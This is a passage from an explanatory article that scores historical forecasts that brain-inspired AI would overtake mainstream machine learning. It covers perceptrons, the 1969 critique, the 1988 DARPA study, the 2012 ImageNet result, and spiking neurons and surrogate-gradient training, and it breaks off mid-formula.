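# Forecasts that brain-inspired AI would overtake mainstream machine learning, and how they fared

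## What was predicted, and what counts as overtaking

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have always proposed to make machines intelligent by studying or copying the brain. In 1943 the neuroscientist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described the nerve cell as a small logical device. In 1958 the US Navy unveiled the perceptron, a machine that learned by adjusting the connections between such devices. Since then researchers, government agencies and companies have repeatedly forecast that studying or copying the brain would lead to the decisive advance in AI.

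A decisive advance here is one that overtakes mainstream machine learning, meaning the methods with the best general results and most of the investment at a given date. From the 1960s to the 1980s the mainstream was AI built from hand-written rules, and since about 2012 it has been the deep neural network, which has many layers of artificial neurons. Deep networks descend from McCulloch and Pitts's idea, which makes the forecasts harder to judge.

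### Artificial and living neurons

An artificial neuron is a short piece of arithmetic. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, define it as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant called the bias, followed by a non-linear function. With two inputs the sum is

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Suppose each input is 0 or 1, both weights are 1, the bias is −1, and the function gives 1 when z is above zero and 0 otherwise. With both inputs on, z = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the output is 1. With one input on, z = 0, and with neither on, z = −1, so the output is 0 in both cases. The neuron therefore computes logical AND. With a bias of 0, the same neuron computes OR.

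Modern networks mostly use smoother functions than this on-off threshold. A common one returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise. Some non-linear step is essential because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum, so a hundred purely linear layers could do no more than one.

A single artificial neuron also cannot compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is on. The neuron would have to output 0 with both inputs off, and each input alone would have to push z above zero. Both weights would then be positive, so turning on both inputs would push z higher still, and the neuron would output 1 where XOR requires 0. Computing XOR takes a second layer.

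A living neuron is a cell, and is far more complicated than an artificial one. It receives chemical signals from thousands of other neurons through branches called dendrites, and sends brief electrical pulses, or spikes, along a fibre called the axon. Some neurons excite their neighbours and others inhibit them. Many signal a quantity by how fast they fire. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) gives the example of a maggot's stretch sensor, a single cell with 130 inputs and 200 outputs that fires faster the further the body stretches.

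A neuron's dendrites do some of its computing. Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, simulated human cortical neurons in biophysical detail and drove them with two streams of input. Either stream alone made the cell fire, but both together held the dendrite at a high, steady voltage that suppressed firing, so a single cell produced the XOR pattern. The effect disappeared when all the inputs arrived at the same instant.

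Another way to measure the gap is to train an artificial network to imitate a single living neuron. Quanta Magazine reports that this takes between five and eight layers. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reports that human neurons need deeper networks than rat neurons do. These figures measure how hard a neuron is to copy, but most of the forecasts depend on how much of a neuron's complexity is needed for intelligence, which the figures don't settle.

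### The methods in outline

Training a network means finding good weights, and a large network has billions of them. Backpropagation is the method that computes how much each weight contributed to an error. A program compares the network's output with the right answer and expresses the gap as a single number D, for instance the average squared difference. It then works backwards from the last layer to the first, using the chain rule of calculus, to find how D would change with a small change in each weight w. Every weight moves a little in the direction that reduces the error:

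w ← w − η ∂D/∂w

where η is a small step size. If the derivative is 2 and the step size 0.01, the weight falls by 0.02. The program repeats this over a great many examples. Neuroscience did not directly supply the method, and most neuroscientists doubt that the brain uses it. One reason, which Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, sets out, is that the error signal has to travel back through an exact mirror image of the forward weights, while synapses, the junctions between living neurons, generally carry signals one way.

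Symbolic AI does not use this kind of training. Programmers write explicit rules and logical representations ("if it has feathers, it is a bird"), and the program draws conclusions from them. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), researchers pursued the rule-based approach to pattern recognition until the 1980s, when the computing needed for tasks such as classifying images exactly became too great.

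Units in a spiking neural network communicate with brief pulses instead of continuous numbers. A typical unit adds up the pulses it receives, loses part of the total over time, and sends out a pulse when the total crosses a threshold, then resets. The timing of the pulses therefore matters as well as their number. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes spiking networks as the most developed branch of brain-inspired models. It also identifies a central difficulty in training those with feedback loops: working out which earlier event caused a later error.

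A neuromorphic chip has circuits that imitate features of nervous systems. An ordinary processor spends much of its energy moving data to and from a separate memory. Neuromorphic designers place memory beside computation and let a circuit work only when a signal reaches it. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach for saving energy. Spiking networks and neuromorphic chips are often used together, but either can exist without the other.

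Whole brain emulation is the most literal form of copying. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, define it as a computer model that matches a brain's internal causal workings at a chosen level of physical detail. They contrast it with a simulation, which need only give the same outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary can reproduce the author's style, but asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Building one requires recording the activity of a living brain, mapping its wiring, and running the resulting model in contact with a body or an environment. (In looser everyday use, "brain simulation" covers any detailed computer model of brain tissue.)

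### Three degrees of brain inspiration

An approach is brain-inspired if its advocates justify it by its likeness to the brain, which can be loose, functional or close. Loosely inspired approaches borrow only the idea, known as connectionism, that intelligence can arise from many simple units whose connection strengths are learned. Functionally inspired approaches borrow an algorithm that neuroscientists think the brain uses, such as predictive coding, in which each level of the cortex is thought to predict the activity of the level below it and receive only the prediction errors in return. Closely inspired approaches reproduce the brain's physical features, such as spikes, anatomy or the behaviour of particular cell types, and in the extreme case an entire brain.

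Some methods fit more than one of these categories. The convolutional network, long the standard tool for recognising images, has layers that detect edges first and larger shapes later, an arrangement that derives from findings about the visual cortex of cats. But its units compute the same simple sums described above, and programmers train it by backpropagation. It is best classed as a loosely inspired network with one functional borrowing.

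Whether brain-inspired AI has overtaken the mainstream depends on what counts as brain-inspired. It has if loose inspiration is enough. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole account of general-purpose AI on neural networks, which it describes as "loosely inspired" by biological brains. AI closely inspired by the brain has not overtaken the mainstream. Most leading systems are transformers, networks that use an "attention" mechanism to weigh the relevant parts of their input. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* calls them strikingly un-brain-like because they lack internal dynamics and cannot tell time. For functional inspiration the answer is mixed, because the mainstream has absorbed some ideas with a counterpart in the brain but not others. How much the mainstream owes to neuroscience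 is disputed.

This explains why informed people reach opposite conclusions about the same history. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) describes neural networks as a clear example of what AI gains from neuroscience, and Hurt, in *AI and the Human Brain*, quotes the view that the most biologically inspired models have performed best. Jurafsky and Martin write that modern language processing no longer draws on the early biological inspiration. The view Hurt quotes is right when neural networks are compared with hand-written rules, but not when spiking networks are compared with transformers, since spiking networks are more biological and perform worse.

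Resemblance to the brain is also a poor measure of performance. In *A Rubric for Human-like Agents and NeuroAI*, Momennejad (2022) discusses NeuroAI, the research programme that seeks to improve AI with findings from neuroscience and to model brains with AI. She separates three goals, human-like behaviour, neural plausibility and engineering success, and argues that success at one does not guarantee success at the others. Chess programs, for instance, play at a superhuman level, but they do not choose moves as people do and have not taught neuroscientists anything about the brain. Cronin (2014), in *It works like the brain. So?*, similarly argued that a system can resemble the brain in many ways, only a fraction of which will turn out to matter. A forecast that brain-like methods will win therefore needs to specify which features of the brain are supposed to give them the advantage.

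Forecasters have predicted that brain-inspired AI would overtake mainstream machine learning in one of four ways. Networks of simple units would learn from examples what programmers could not write down as rules. Spiking networks on brain-like chips would compute with far less energy and eventually do more than conventional machines. A detailed enough simulation of the brain would become intelligent because the brain is intelligent. A correct theory of how the cortex works would yield a better learning algorithm than those engineers had designed.

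### How to mark a forecast

A forecast can be scored only if it contains a claim, a date and an observable outcome. Many statements about the brain and AI lack at least one of these. The neuroscientist Srikanth Ramaswamy, for example, told Quanta Magazine that adding biological detail "would play a huge role" in enabling networks to reason. This may well be true, but it has no date, and no agreed test would show that biological detail had played a huge role.

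Forecasts about brain-inspired AI often combine three predictions. The first is that a brain-inspired approach will overtake the mainstream, which means that it will become the method with the best general results and most of the investment. A record on one benchmark or a lower electricity bill does not meet that standard. The second, weaker prediction is that the approach will be useful in a niche or as a component that the mainstream absorbs. The third is only that the mainstream will stall. If it does, a brain-inspired method might replace it, but an unrelated method might do so instead, or nothing might replace it for a long time. A better method might also overtake the mainstream without a stall.

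Fellous and colleagues provide a clear example of the second kind. Their aims for neuromorphic engineering include a chip-based twin of the mouse brain, built from its complete wiring map, within five years, a monkey equivalent within ten, and an AI supercomputer that draws less than one kilowatt after twenty years or more. These aims have dates and checkable outcomes, but they are partly a wish list, and the researchers warn that the five-year aims may be too optimistic. Even if engineers met every aim, transformers could still hold the best general results, so the list should not count for or against Fellous and colleagues as a forecast of overtaking. As for stalling, Bengio and colleagues call it plausible that AI progress will slow or plateau by 2030, but they find continued or faster progress plausible too, so their range of scenarios can't be marked right or wrong.

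Each qualifying forecast is marked on direction, date and mechanism. The direction mark shows whether the predicted event happened at all, even if late, and the date mark shows whether it happened on time. If the event did happen, the mechanism mark shows whether it happened for the predicted reason. This mark matters most to readers who want to learn from the record, because a forecaster who was right for the wrong reason gives them less reason to trust the next forecast.

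A forecast can be right about the direction of change but wrong about its date and mechanism. As an invented example, suppose a researcher had predicted in 1985 that networks of simple learning units would replace hand-written rules as the main method of AI by 2000. The researcher's reason was that machines would learn as the brain does, by strengthening the connection between two units whenever both are active, a rule the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed for living neurons in 1949. This is a claim of overtaking, with a deadline and a visible outcome. The direction is right, because networks of simple units are now the mainstream, but the date is about twelve years too early. The mechanism is also wrong, because these networks learn by backpropagation, which adjusts each weight according to its share of the final error, not according to which units were active together.

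Small changes to the forecast's wording would change its marks. If the researcher had said only that networks would be doing useful commercial work by 2000, the forecast would have been right on direction and date, since several American banks were using them to read handwritten digits on cheques from the mid-1990s. If the researcher had said only that rule-based pattern recognition would stall by 2000, the forecast would also have been right, but it would not have identified a replacement. If the researcher had named spiking networks instead of networks of simple units, the forecast would have been wrong on direction, and it would still be wrong in late 2026.

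## Learning networks against symbolic AI, 1958 to 2012

Networks of simple units that learn from examples are the only brain-inspired approach to have overtaken the mainstream, and they did so 54 years after their first public demonstration. In between, most AI researchers abandoned the idea, returned to it and then largely abandoned it again. Both its champions and its critics made forecasts.

### How the perceptron learned

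Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, wanted to explain how brains remember and perceive. Rosenblatt (1958) described his answer, the perceptron, in the laboratory's magazine. An image falls on a grid of sensory points, which serves as the retina. Behind the grid are association units, each wired to randomly chosen sensory points, and each unit fires if its points supply enough signal. A response unit then outputs 1 or 0, depending on which of two equal groups of association units sends it the stronger signal.

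To teach the machine to answer 1 to squares and 0 to circles, the experimenter shows it a square and forces the answer 1, which strengthens every unit in the "1" group that fired. Showing it a circle and forcing the answer 0 strengthens the active units in the "0" group. A square in a new position will probably activate more of the units strengthened by earlier squares than of those strengthened by circles, so the machine tends to answer 1. Rosenblatt calculated that a perceptron with 100 association units in each group, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would be right on 92% of shapes it had seen and 85% of new ones. With endless training, both figures would settle at about 89%, and adding units would bring them closer to 100%.

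This version strengthens whatever was active, even if the machine had already answered correctly. Rosenblatt (1961), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, also covered training by error correction, which is what textbooks now call the perceptron rule. It changes the weights only after a mistake. If xᵢ is the signal from association unit i, y the machine's answer and t the right answer, then

wᵢ ← wᵢ + (t − y)xᵢ

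b ← b + (t − y)

When the output is correct, t − y is zero and the weights do not change. The weight on every active input increases if the output is 0 but should have been 1, and decreases if the output is 1 but should have been 0.

The machine can learn logical OR, for example, in four corrections. Both weights and the bias start at zero, and the machine receives the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) repeatedly in that order. Its first mistake is on (0,1), where z = 0 and it answers 0, so w₂ and b each rise to 1. The new bias makes it answer 1 to (0,0) on the next pass, so b falls back to 0. It then gets (1,0) wrong, which raises w₁ and b to 1, and a final mistake on (0,0) returns b to 0. Both weights are now 1 and the bias is 0, and the machine makes no more mistakes. A convergence theorem in Rosenblatt's book guarantees that the rule will find suitable weights in a finite number of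 corrections whenever such weights exist.

### What Rosenblatt, the Navy and the newspapers said

The Office of Naval Research, which paid for the work, presented Rosenblatt's perceptron to the press in Washington in July 1958. The machine did not exist yet, so Rosenblatt simulated it on an IBM 704. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, reproduces the New York Times account. The simulated perceptron was shown squares on the left or right of a field and identified the correct side in 97 of 100 trials. Olazaran points out that this was an easy task for it, since it measured similarity by how much two images overlapped on the retina. He argues that it could not have distinguished squares from triangles of about the same size if the experimenters had mixed them on both sides.

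The most famous claim from the event came from the Navy, Rosenblatt's sponsor, which according to the New York Times expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The newspaper attributed different predictions to Rosenblatt. He said that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, that print, handwriting and spoken commands were within reach, and that translating speech from one language into another needed one more, difficult step. But Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes Rosenblatt himself as also claiming that it would be possible to build conscious brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line.

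Journalists then added more claims. The New Yorker called the perceptron the first serious rival to the human brain, and an Oklahoma newspaper ran a headline about a Frankenstein monster. Rosenblatt later compared the popular press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and insisted that the perceptron was primarily a model of the brain and only secondarily an invention. But Marshall Yovits, who managed the Navy's funding, told Olazaran that his office welcomed the publicity because a government agency needs press releases to keep public support.

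Rosenblatt's own article from that summer is the fairest basis for judging his forecasts. He was more cautious about uses than the press reports were. He wrote that reading and obeying speech were possible "in principle", that a translator lay a stage beyond, and that automatic pilots and robot space passengers were further off. He expected no practical applications soon and would not say whether the next stage would take two years or ten. But his claims about learning were bolder than anything the newspapers attributed to him. He opened by predicting the imminent birth of a machine that would identify its surroundings "without any human training or control", and he stated a theorem that a perceptron whose memory traces slowly decay will sort any environment into meaningful classes unaided. Open Book Collective's description of a recent book on the machine divides the blame for overselling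 among the sponsors, the press and the inventor, which seems right.

The finished machine, the Mark I, filled a room and had 400 light sensors. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes film from the mid-1960s in which a researcher trains it to tell men from women. The machine classifies George Harrison of the Beatles as a woman because of his hair.

### The limits of a single layer

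The convergence theorem applies only when suitable weights exist. XOR is the standard example of a function for which they don't. If a single unit is off when both inputs are off, and on when either input is on alone, it will also be on when both inputs are on, where XOR requires it to be off. No weights fit, so the learning rule keeps adjusting them forever.

A second layer lets the network compute XOR, which is 1 only when exactly one of two inputs is active. One unit computes OR, another computes AND, and a third adds their outputs with weights of 1 and −1 respectively and no bias. One active input gives 1 − 0 = 1, two give 1 − 1 = 0, and none gives 0 − 0 = 0.

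Rosenblatt's machine already had an extra layer, its random association units, but it did not train them. It could have computed XOR if one of these units happened to respond only when both inputs were active. Relying on chance was harder for larger problems. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied parity, an extension of XOR in which the task is to determine whether the number of active points in an image is odd. They proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit takes input from every point. On the Mark I, that unit would have needed connections to all 400 sensors.

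These results concerned machines with one trained layer. Minsky and Papert had no theorem about networks that trained several layers, but they made a forecast about them that was more influential than Rosenblatt's. They thought the extension to several layers would probably be "sterile", because they saw no reason to expect the convergence theorem and the simple perceptron's other attractions to carry over. They called it an important research problem to confirm or reject this judgement.

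The book did not end neural network research by itself. Olazaran shows that supporters of symbolic AI were already winning the argument in 1963, when Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left neural networks out of the field's main collection of papers because they judged progress "barely discernible". He also found that Minsky and Papert began their study partly because of how agencies were allocating research money. The Pentagon's research arm, now called the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), backed the symbolic approach. AI as a whole did well in these years. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a community that grew steadily through the 1970s, and four of the first ten winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, were AI specialists.

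Symbolic AI also attracted extravagant forecasts. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. Charles Rosen, whose robot was the subject, told Olazaran that the article contained a lot of rubbish but had brought his group useful notoriety.

### The revival of 1986

Training a middle layer requires knowing how much each of its units contributed to the final error. Rosenblatt had seen this problem, and his book has a section on "back-propagating" corrections from the output towards the input. But his units were either on or off. A small change in a weight usually leaves such a unit unchanged, so it doesn't show which direction of adjustment would reduce the error.

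In 1986 the psychologist David Rumelhart, with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, described networks that used a smooth S-shaped curve in place of the threshold. With this curve, a small change in any weight produces a small change in the error, and backpropagation can calculate that effect for the weights in every layer. Others had derived the method earlier, but Rumelhart and his colleagues demonstrated that middle units trained this way learn useful features on their own. That same year Rumelhart and James McClelland published the two-volume *Parallel Distributed Processing*, which became the handbook of the revived connectionist movement.

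MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) describes a sonar experiment by Terrence Sejnowski in which one of the new networks learned to tell a mine-like metal cylinder on the sea floor from a rock. The network had 60 inputs for the strength of an echo at different frequencies, up to 24 middle units and two outputs, one for each kind of object. After about 30,000 training trials on 104 echoes, it classified 90% of another 104 correctly. Human operators and conventional classifiers did about as well. Another network, which sorted spoken vowels, matched the error rate of the best conventional method. The accuracy of both networks was unremarkable, and their attraction was that nobody had written any rules for them.

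### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

The most searching criticism of the revival was philosophical. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, two defenders of the symbolic view of the mind, argued that networks could not explain thought however well they classified echoes. The argument, which Olazaran summarises, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that Mary loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Mary.
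2. It is systematic because thoughts have parts. The same symbol for Mary appears in both thoughts, and mental processes depend on how the symbols are arranged.
3. The units of a network have no arrangement of this kind. One unit can only excite or inhibit another, more or less strongly.
4. A network therefore cannot explain systematic thought unless someone has wired it to run a system of symbols. In that case it is merely the hardware, and the explanation is still symbolic.

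Connectionists had already answered a milder version of this objection. In 1985 the psychologist Donald Broadbent argued that a network that spreads each memory over many units cannot compute anything that ordinary storage cannot. Rumelhart and McClelland replied that psychologists also want to know how long a computation takes and how it degrades under load, and that two systems that compute the same thing may differ in both.

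The best answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument attacks its third premise. Paul Smolensky showed that a pattern of activity can have parts even though no single unit stands for any of them. His method represents Mary, Paul, the role of lover and the role of beloved each by a list of numbers. To encode Mary loving Paul, it multiplies every number for Mary by every number for the lover, does the same for Paul and the beloved, and adds the two resulting grids. The total differs from the one for Paul loving Mary, and simple arithmetic recovers who fills which role. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that this shows only that a network can be systematic. They argued that human minds apparently have to be systematic, and that nothing about networks explains why.

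For a long time experiments supported the critics. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni taught recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to carry out commands such as "run twice" and "walk twice", but taught them "jump" only by itself. The networks succeeded about 1% of the time when asked to "jump twice". In 2023 the same two researchers trained a standard transformer on a long series of small puzzles, each with its own invented vocabulary. The transformer then combined new words about as systematically as people did.

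Large language models have no built-in symbol system either, and they learn by predicting text, which is a form of large-scale statistical learning. Yet they handle "Mary loves Paul" and "Paul loves Mary" without difficulty. The lapses researchers have found are of a different kind. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. The model could answer in both directions when the fact was in the prompt, so the failure was in retrieving a stored fact in reverse.

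The argument was therefore wrong as a prediction about what trained networks could do. Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted that analysing statistical relations accounts for much of mental processing, but in language models it has produced most of the behaviour they thought required symbols. Their deeper claim, that symbols explain such behaviour, has survived better. They could still defend it if a trained network turned out to have built something like a symbol system inside itself. Even then, nobody would have had to build the symbols in, and the practical dispute between connectionism and symbolic AI was about whether someone had to.

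### The DARPA study

About 2,000 people attended a conference on neural networks in San Diego in the summer of 1987. DARPA, which had largely abandoned the field two decades before, commissioned a national study to find out whether the excitement was justified. The study's panels heard about 250 presentations between October 1987 and February 1988. The physicist Richard Feynman, who spoke to the panels shortly before his death, gave them three questions that they kept repeating: what good are neural networks, how do you know, and what other techniques would do the same job?

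The answers were sobering. Researchers described 77 applications to the study, of which MIT Lincoln Laboratory counted four in the field:

- a system that judged loan applicants as well as the best human loan officers
- a monitor for a light-bulb production line
- a speech recogniser with a vocabulary of 100 words
- a device that steadied the signal on long-distance telephone lines

The telephone device was the greatest commercial success, and it consisted of one neuron. None of the four used special neural network hardware.

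The panels blamed the computers. They measured a network's size by its number of connections, which they called interconnects, and its speed by how many interconnects a machine could process per second. Processing each one takes one multiplication and one addition. Machines of the time managed roughly 10⁷ interconnects per second, while the panels estimated 10⁹ for a fly and 10¹⁶ for a human being. They projected that within five or six years new technology would store about 10¹⁰ interconnects and process 10¹² per second, a hundred-thousandfold increase in speed. The panels thought conventional digital chips would serve for small networks in the near term, but that neural networks would later have to rely on new technologies such as analog chips (including Carver Mead's at the California Institute of Technology) and optical devices that stored connections as holograms.

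The panels thought it highly unlikely that neural networks would replace either rule-based AI or conventional data processing, and expected them to "find a niche" beside both.

Jasper Lupo, the DARPA official who sponsored the study, expected much more. His personal view, given in the foreword, was that neural networks would be the next major advance in computing technology. He argued that computers had mastered fast arithmetic and then the processing of knowledge that people had written down, and that networks would add the ability to form and organise knowledge. He was less restrained at a conference in 1988, where he reportedly called the technology more important than the atom bomb. *Military Funding* repeats another of his announcements: "The future of machine intelligence is not AI."

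The study led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years, but DARPA committed less than a tenth of that. Pennisi, in *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*, reported the proposal as more than $400 million. Bernard Widrow, the study's director, had wanted to ask for five times as much. In November 1988 the agency announced $33 million and was to decide on more after seeing the results. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) gives 17 months as the period the money was to cover, while Olazaran gives 28. The proposal came to about $49 million a year, and the programme to $23 million or $14 million a year, depending on which period is correct.

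DARPA's deputy director for research, whom Olazaran identifies only as Fields, called the agency's neural network programme a gamble. Small networks had worked on small problems, and the belief was that larger ones would handle large problems. Fields said the theory of neural networks was not good enough to support this belief, so DARPA would look for evidence in experiments.

### Eclipse in the 1990s

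By 1995 neural networks had found specialized uses. Naval Research Reviews' *Science to Applications* (1995) describes a network that detected gear faults that the crew of a Marine Corps helicopter had missed, and notes that most commercial software for reading printed text contained a neural network classifier, usually alongside more traditional methods. At Bell Labs, Yann LeCun's group had trained networks to read handwritten ZIP codes. But the journal's guest editor, Joel Davis of the Office of Naval Research, conceded that neural networks had "not yet revolutionized" intelligent computing. He also reported that analog chips were hard to mass-produce and to keep working over a range of temperatures and voltages.

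The same issue, published one year after the hardware forecast's target date, describes the Ni1000 as the fastest neural network processor. Intel and the company Nestor made the chip with DARPA and Navy money. It performed at most 25 billion interconnect operations per second, a fortieth of the projected 10¹². It could store 1,024 patterns of 256 numbers each, or about 260,000 values, while the study had projected ten billion for a complete system.

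Meanwhile, researchers were moving to other ways of learning from data. The most successful was the support vector machine, which finds the boundary that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. This problem has a single best solution, which a computer can reliably find. Backpropagation offers no such guarantee, and its results depended on the starting weights and the researcher's skill. Support vector machines also did well with the few thousand examples most researchers had. Neural networks were not clearly less accurate. When LeCun and colleagues compared methods on handwritten digits in 1998, their best network had an error rate of 0.7% and the best support vector machine 0.8%. But the support vector machine came close without any knowledge of images built into its structure, and it had a tidier theory.

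Other statistical methods did the same in speech recognition and translation. Statistical learning, most of it not presented as brain-like, displaced hand-written rules in the 1990s and 2000s. The mainstream that neural networks later overtook was therefore statistical rather than symbolic.

### The 2012 ImageNet result

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues assembled from the internet. Its annual competition gave entrants about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. Each program made five guesses about every image in a separate test set, and an image counted as an error if none of the five matched its label.

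In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up, which combined hand-designed image features with a statistical classifier, scored 26.2%. Krizhevsky's network had eight trained layers and 60 million weights. Five of the layers were convolutional, and neuroscience's influence on that design is disputed. The winning entry averaged the predictions of several such networks, but a single one, with an error rate of about 18%, would still have won easily. The team trained the networks with the backpropagation method of 1986, but used a simpler non-linear function and added dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network does not merely memorise its examples.

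The hardware was two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, made for computer games. Each card had 512 processing cores running at 1.54 billion cycles per second, and each core could do one multiplication and one addition per cycle. In DARPA's units, this is

512 × 1.54 × 10⁹ ≈ 0.8 × 10¹² interconnects per second

for one card and 1.6 × 10¹² for the pair, slightly more than the study had projected for 1993 or 1994. Storage still fell short. With four bytes to a weight, the two cards' six gigabytes of memory had room for about 1.5 billion weights, against a projected ten billion, although the network needed far fewer.

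The same units show how much the speed mattered. The network used about 0.7 billion interconnect operations to process one image, and training on an image costs roughly three times as much as processing it. Krizhevsky went through the 1.2 million images about 90 times, so the total was

0.7 × 10⁹ × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations

This would have taken about 700 years at the 10⁷ per second of a typical 1988 machine, and under three days at the projected 10¹². It took five to six days because graphics cards do not always run at full speed. DARPA's panels were therefore right that computing power was holding neural networks back, and the speed they asked for was close to what the breakthrough required.

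Neural networks also lacked training data. The sonar network had learned from 104 examples, and nobody in 1988 could have collected a million labelled photographs. Smithsonian magazine credits the later advance to graphics processors and the internet, neither of which was developed for neural networks.

Deep learning overtook the mainstream within a few years of winning the 2012 ImageNet competition. By 2014, almost all ImageNet entrants were using deep networks. Speech recognition was switching to them at the same time, and Google moved its translation service to neural networks in 2016. By then deep learning had the best results overall and most of the investment.

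### Direction, date and mechanism

| Forecast | Direction | Date | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblatt, 1958: perceptrons will read, obey speech and eventually help to translate it | Right | None given | Partly right |
| Minsky and Papert, 1969: training several layers will prove sterile | Wrong | None given | Does not apply |
| Lupo, 1988: neural networks will be the next major advance in computing | Right | Wrong, if "next" counts as a date | Mostly right |
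| MIT Lincoln Laboratory: networks will find a niche and replace nothing | Wrong | None given | Does not apply |
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory: 10¹² interconnects per second in five or six years | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

The Navy's forecast of a walking, self-reproducing, conscious machine is not in the table because it had no date and there is no agreed test for consciousness.

Rosenblatt gets credit for direction because machines now do everything on his list, using networks whose connections learn. He gets only partial credit for mechanism because he expected networks to rely largely on random wiring and unaided self-organisation. The networks that succeeded had carefully designed layers, and in 2012 they needed more than a million labels supplied by people.

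Minsky and Papert reasoned better than their mark suggests. They doubted that the convergence theorem would extend to several layers, and it does not hold for backpropagation. Their mistake was to assume that a method without that guarantee would be of little use. Good evidence against them took 17 years to appear, and most of the field took another 26 to accept it. The study's forecast of a niche also held up for over twenty years, so anyone marking these forecasts in 2005 would have reached the opposite verdict on several of them.

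The largest supercomputers reached the forecast hardware speed, equivalent to 10¹² interconnects per second, at the end of the 1990s, about five years late, but a graduate student could not buy that speed until about 2010. The panels had made their projection conditional on a balanced development programme, and DARPA funded only a fraction of the one proposed. More money might have produced better analog or optical chips, but there is little reason to think it would have produced the graphics card, which was digital, could do many kinds of arithmetic, and was cheap because millions of people wanted to play games.

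Lupo's reasoning held up better than his timing. He expected networks to matter because they could form knowledge from examples, and this is why they beat hand-written rules. But support vector machines also learned from examples, and they were not modeled on the brain. Deep networks overtook them because they kept improving with more data and more powerful computers. In 1988, DARPA had considered it a gamble to believe that they would.

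## Spiking networks and brain-like chips

While deep networks running on graphics processing units (GPUs) were overtaking other methods, another group of researchers argued that engineers had copied too little of the brain. They wanted to build spiking networks and run them on neuromorphic chips. The main benefit they promised was lower energy use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and they expected machines that shared its principles to need a tiny fraction of the power of ordinary chips. In 2020 the research firm Gartner forecast that neuromorphic chips would displace GPUs by 2025.

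Brain-like chips have not displaced GPUs and similar conventional chips, which still run the leading AI systems in late 2026. Brain-like chips do use less energy on some narrow tasks, but much of the saving comes from keeping memory close to computation, which does not require spikes.

### How a spiking neuron works

The standard spiking unit is called the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its running total of input is a voltage, the membrane potential U. Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, give the equation as

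τ dU/dt = −(U − U_rest) + RI

Here I is the incoming current, R the neuron's resistance, U_rest the level U drains to, and τ a constant that sets how slowly it drains.

Computers simulate this in small time steps. With a resting level of 0 and a threshold of 1, the update is

U[n+1] = βU[n] + I[n] − S[n]

The last term resets the neuron: S[n] is 1 if it spiked at step n and 0 if it did not. The factor β = exp(−Δt/τ) is the share of the potential that survives one step of length Δt. Suppose β is 0.8, the potential starts at zero and the input is always 0.5:

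| Step | Left from last step | Input | Reset | U | Spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | No |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.90 | No |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.22 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.48 | No |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.88 | No |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.20 | Yes |

This neuron fires every third step. A constant input of 0.15 would never make it fire, because the leak would balance the input once U reached 0.75. Timing also matters. Two pulses of 0.6 that arrive together lift U to 1.2 and cause a spike. If they arrive three steps apart, the first has shrunk to 0.31 when the second arrives, and U reaches only 0.91.

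### Training through a spike

Spiking units pose the same problem for backpropagation as Rosenblatt's on-off units, because a small change in a weight usually leaves the error unchanged. At step 2 in the table, U is 0.90, and increasing a weight by one per cent would raise it to about 0.91, still too low to produce a spike. The slope of the spike with respect to U is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined.

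Surrogate gradients work around it. The network still produces all-or-nothing spikes when it runs, but the training program substitutes the slope of a smooth curve when it sends errors backwards. One common choice is

1 / (1 + k|U − 1|)²

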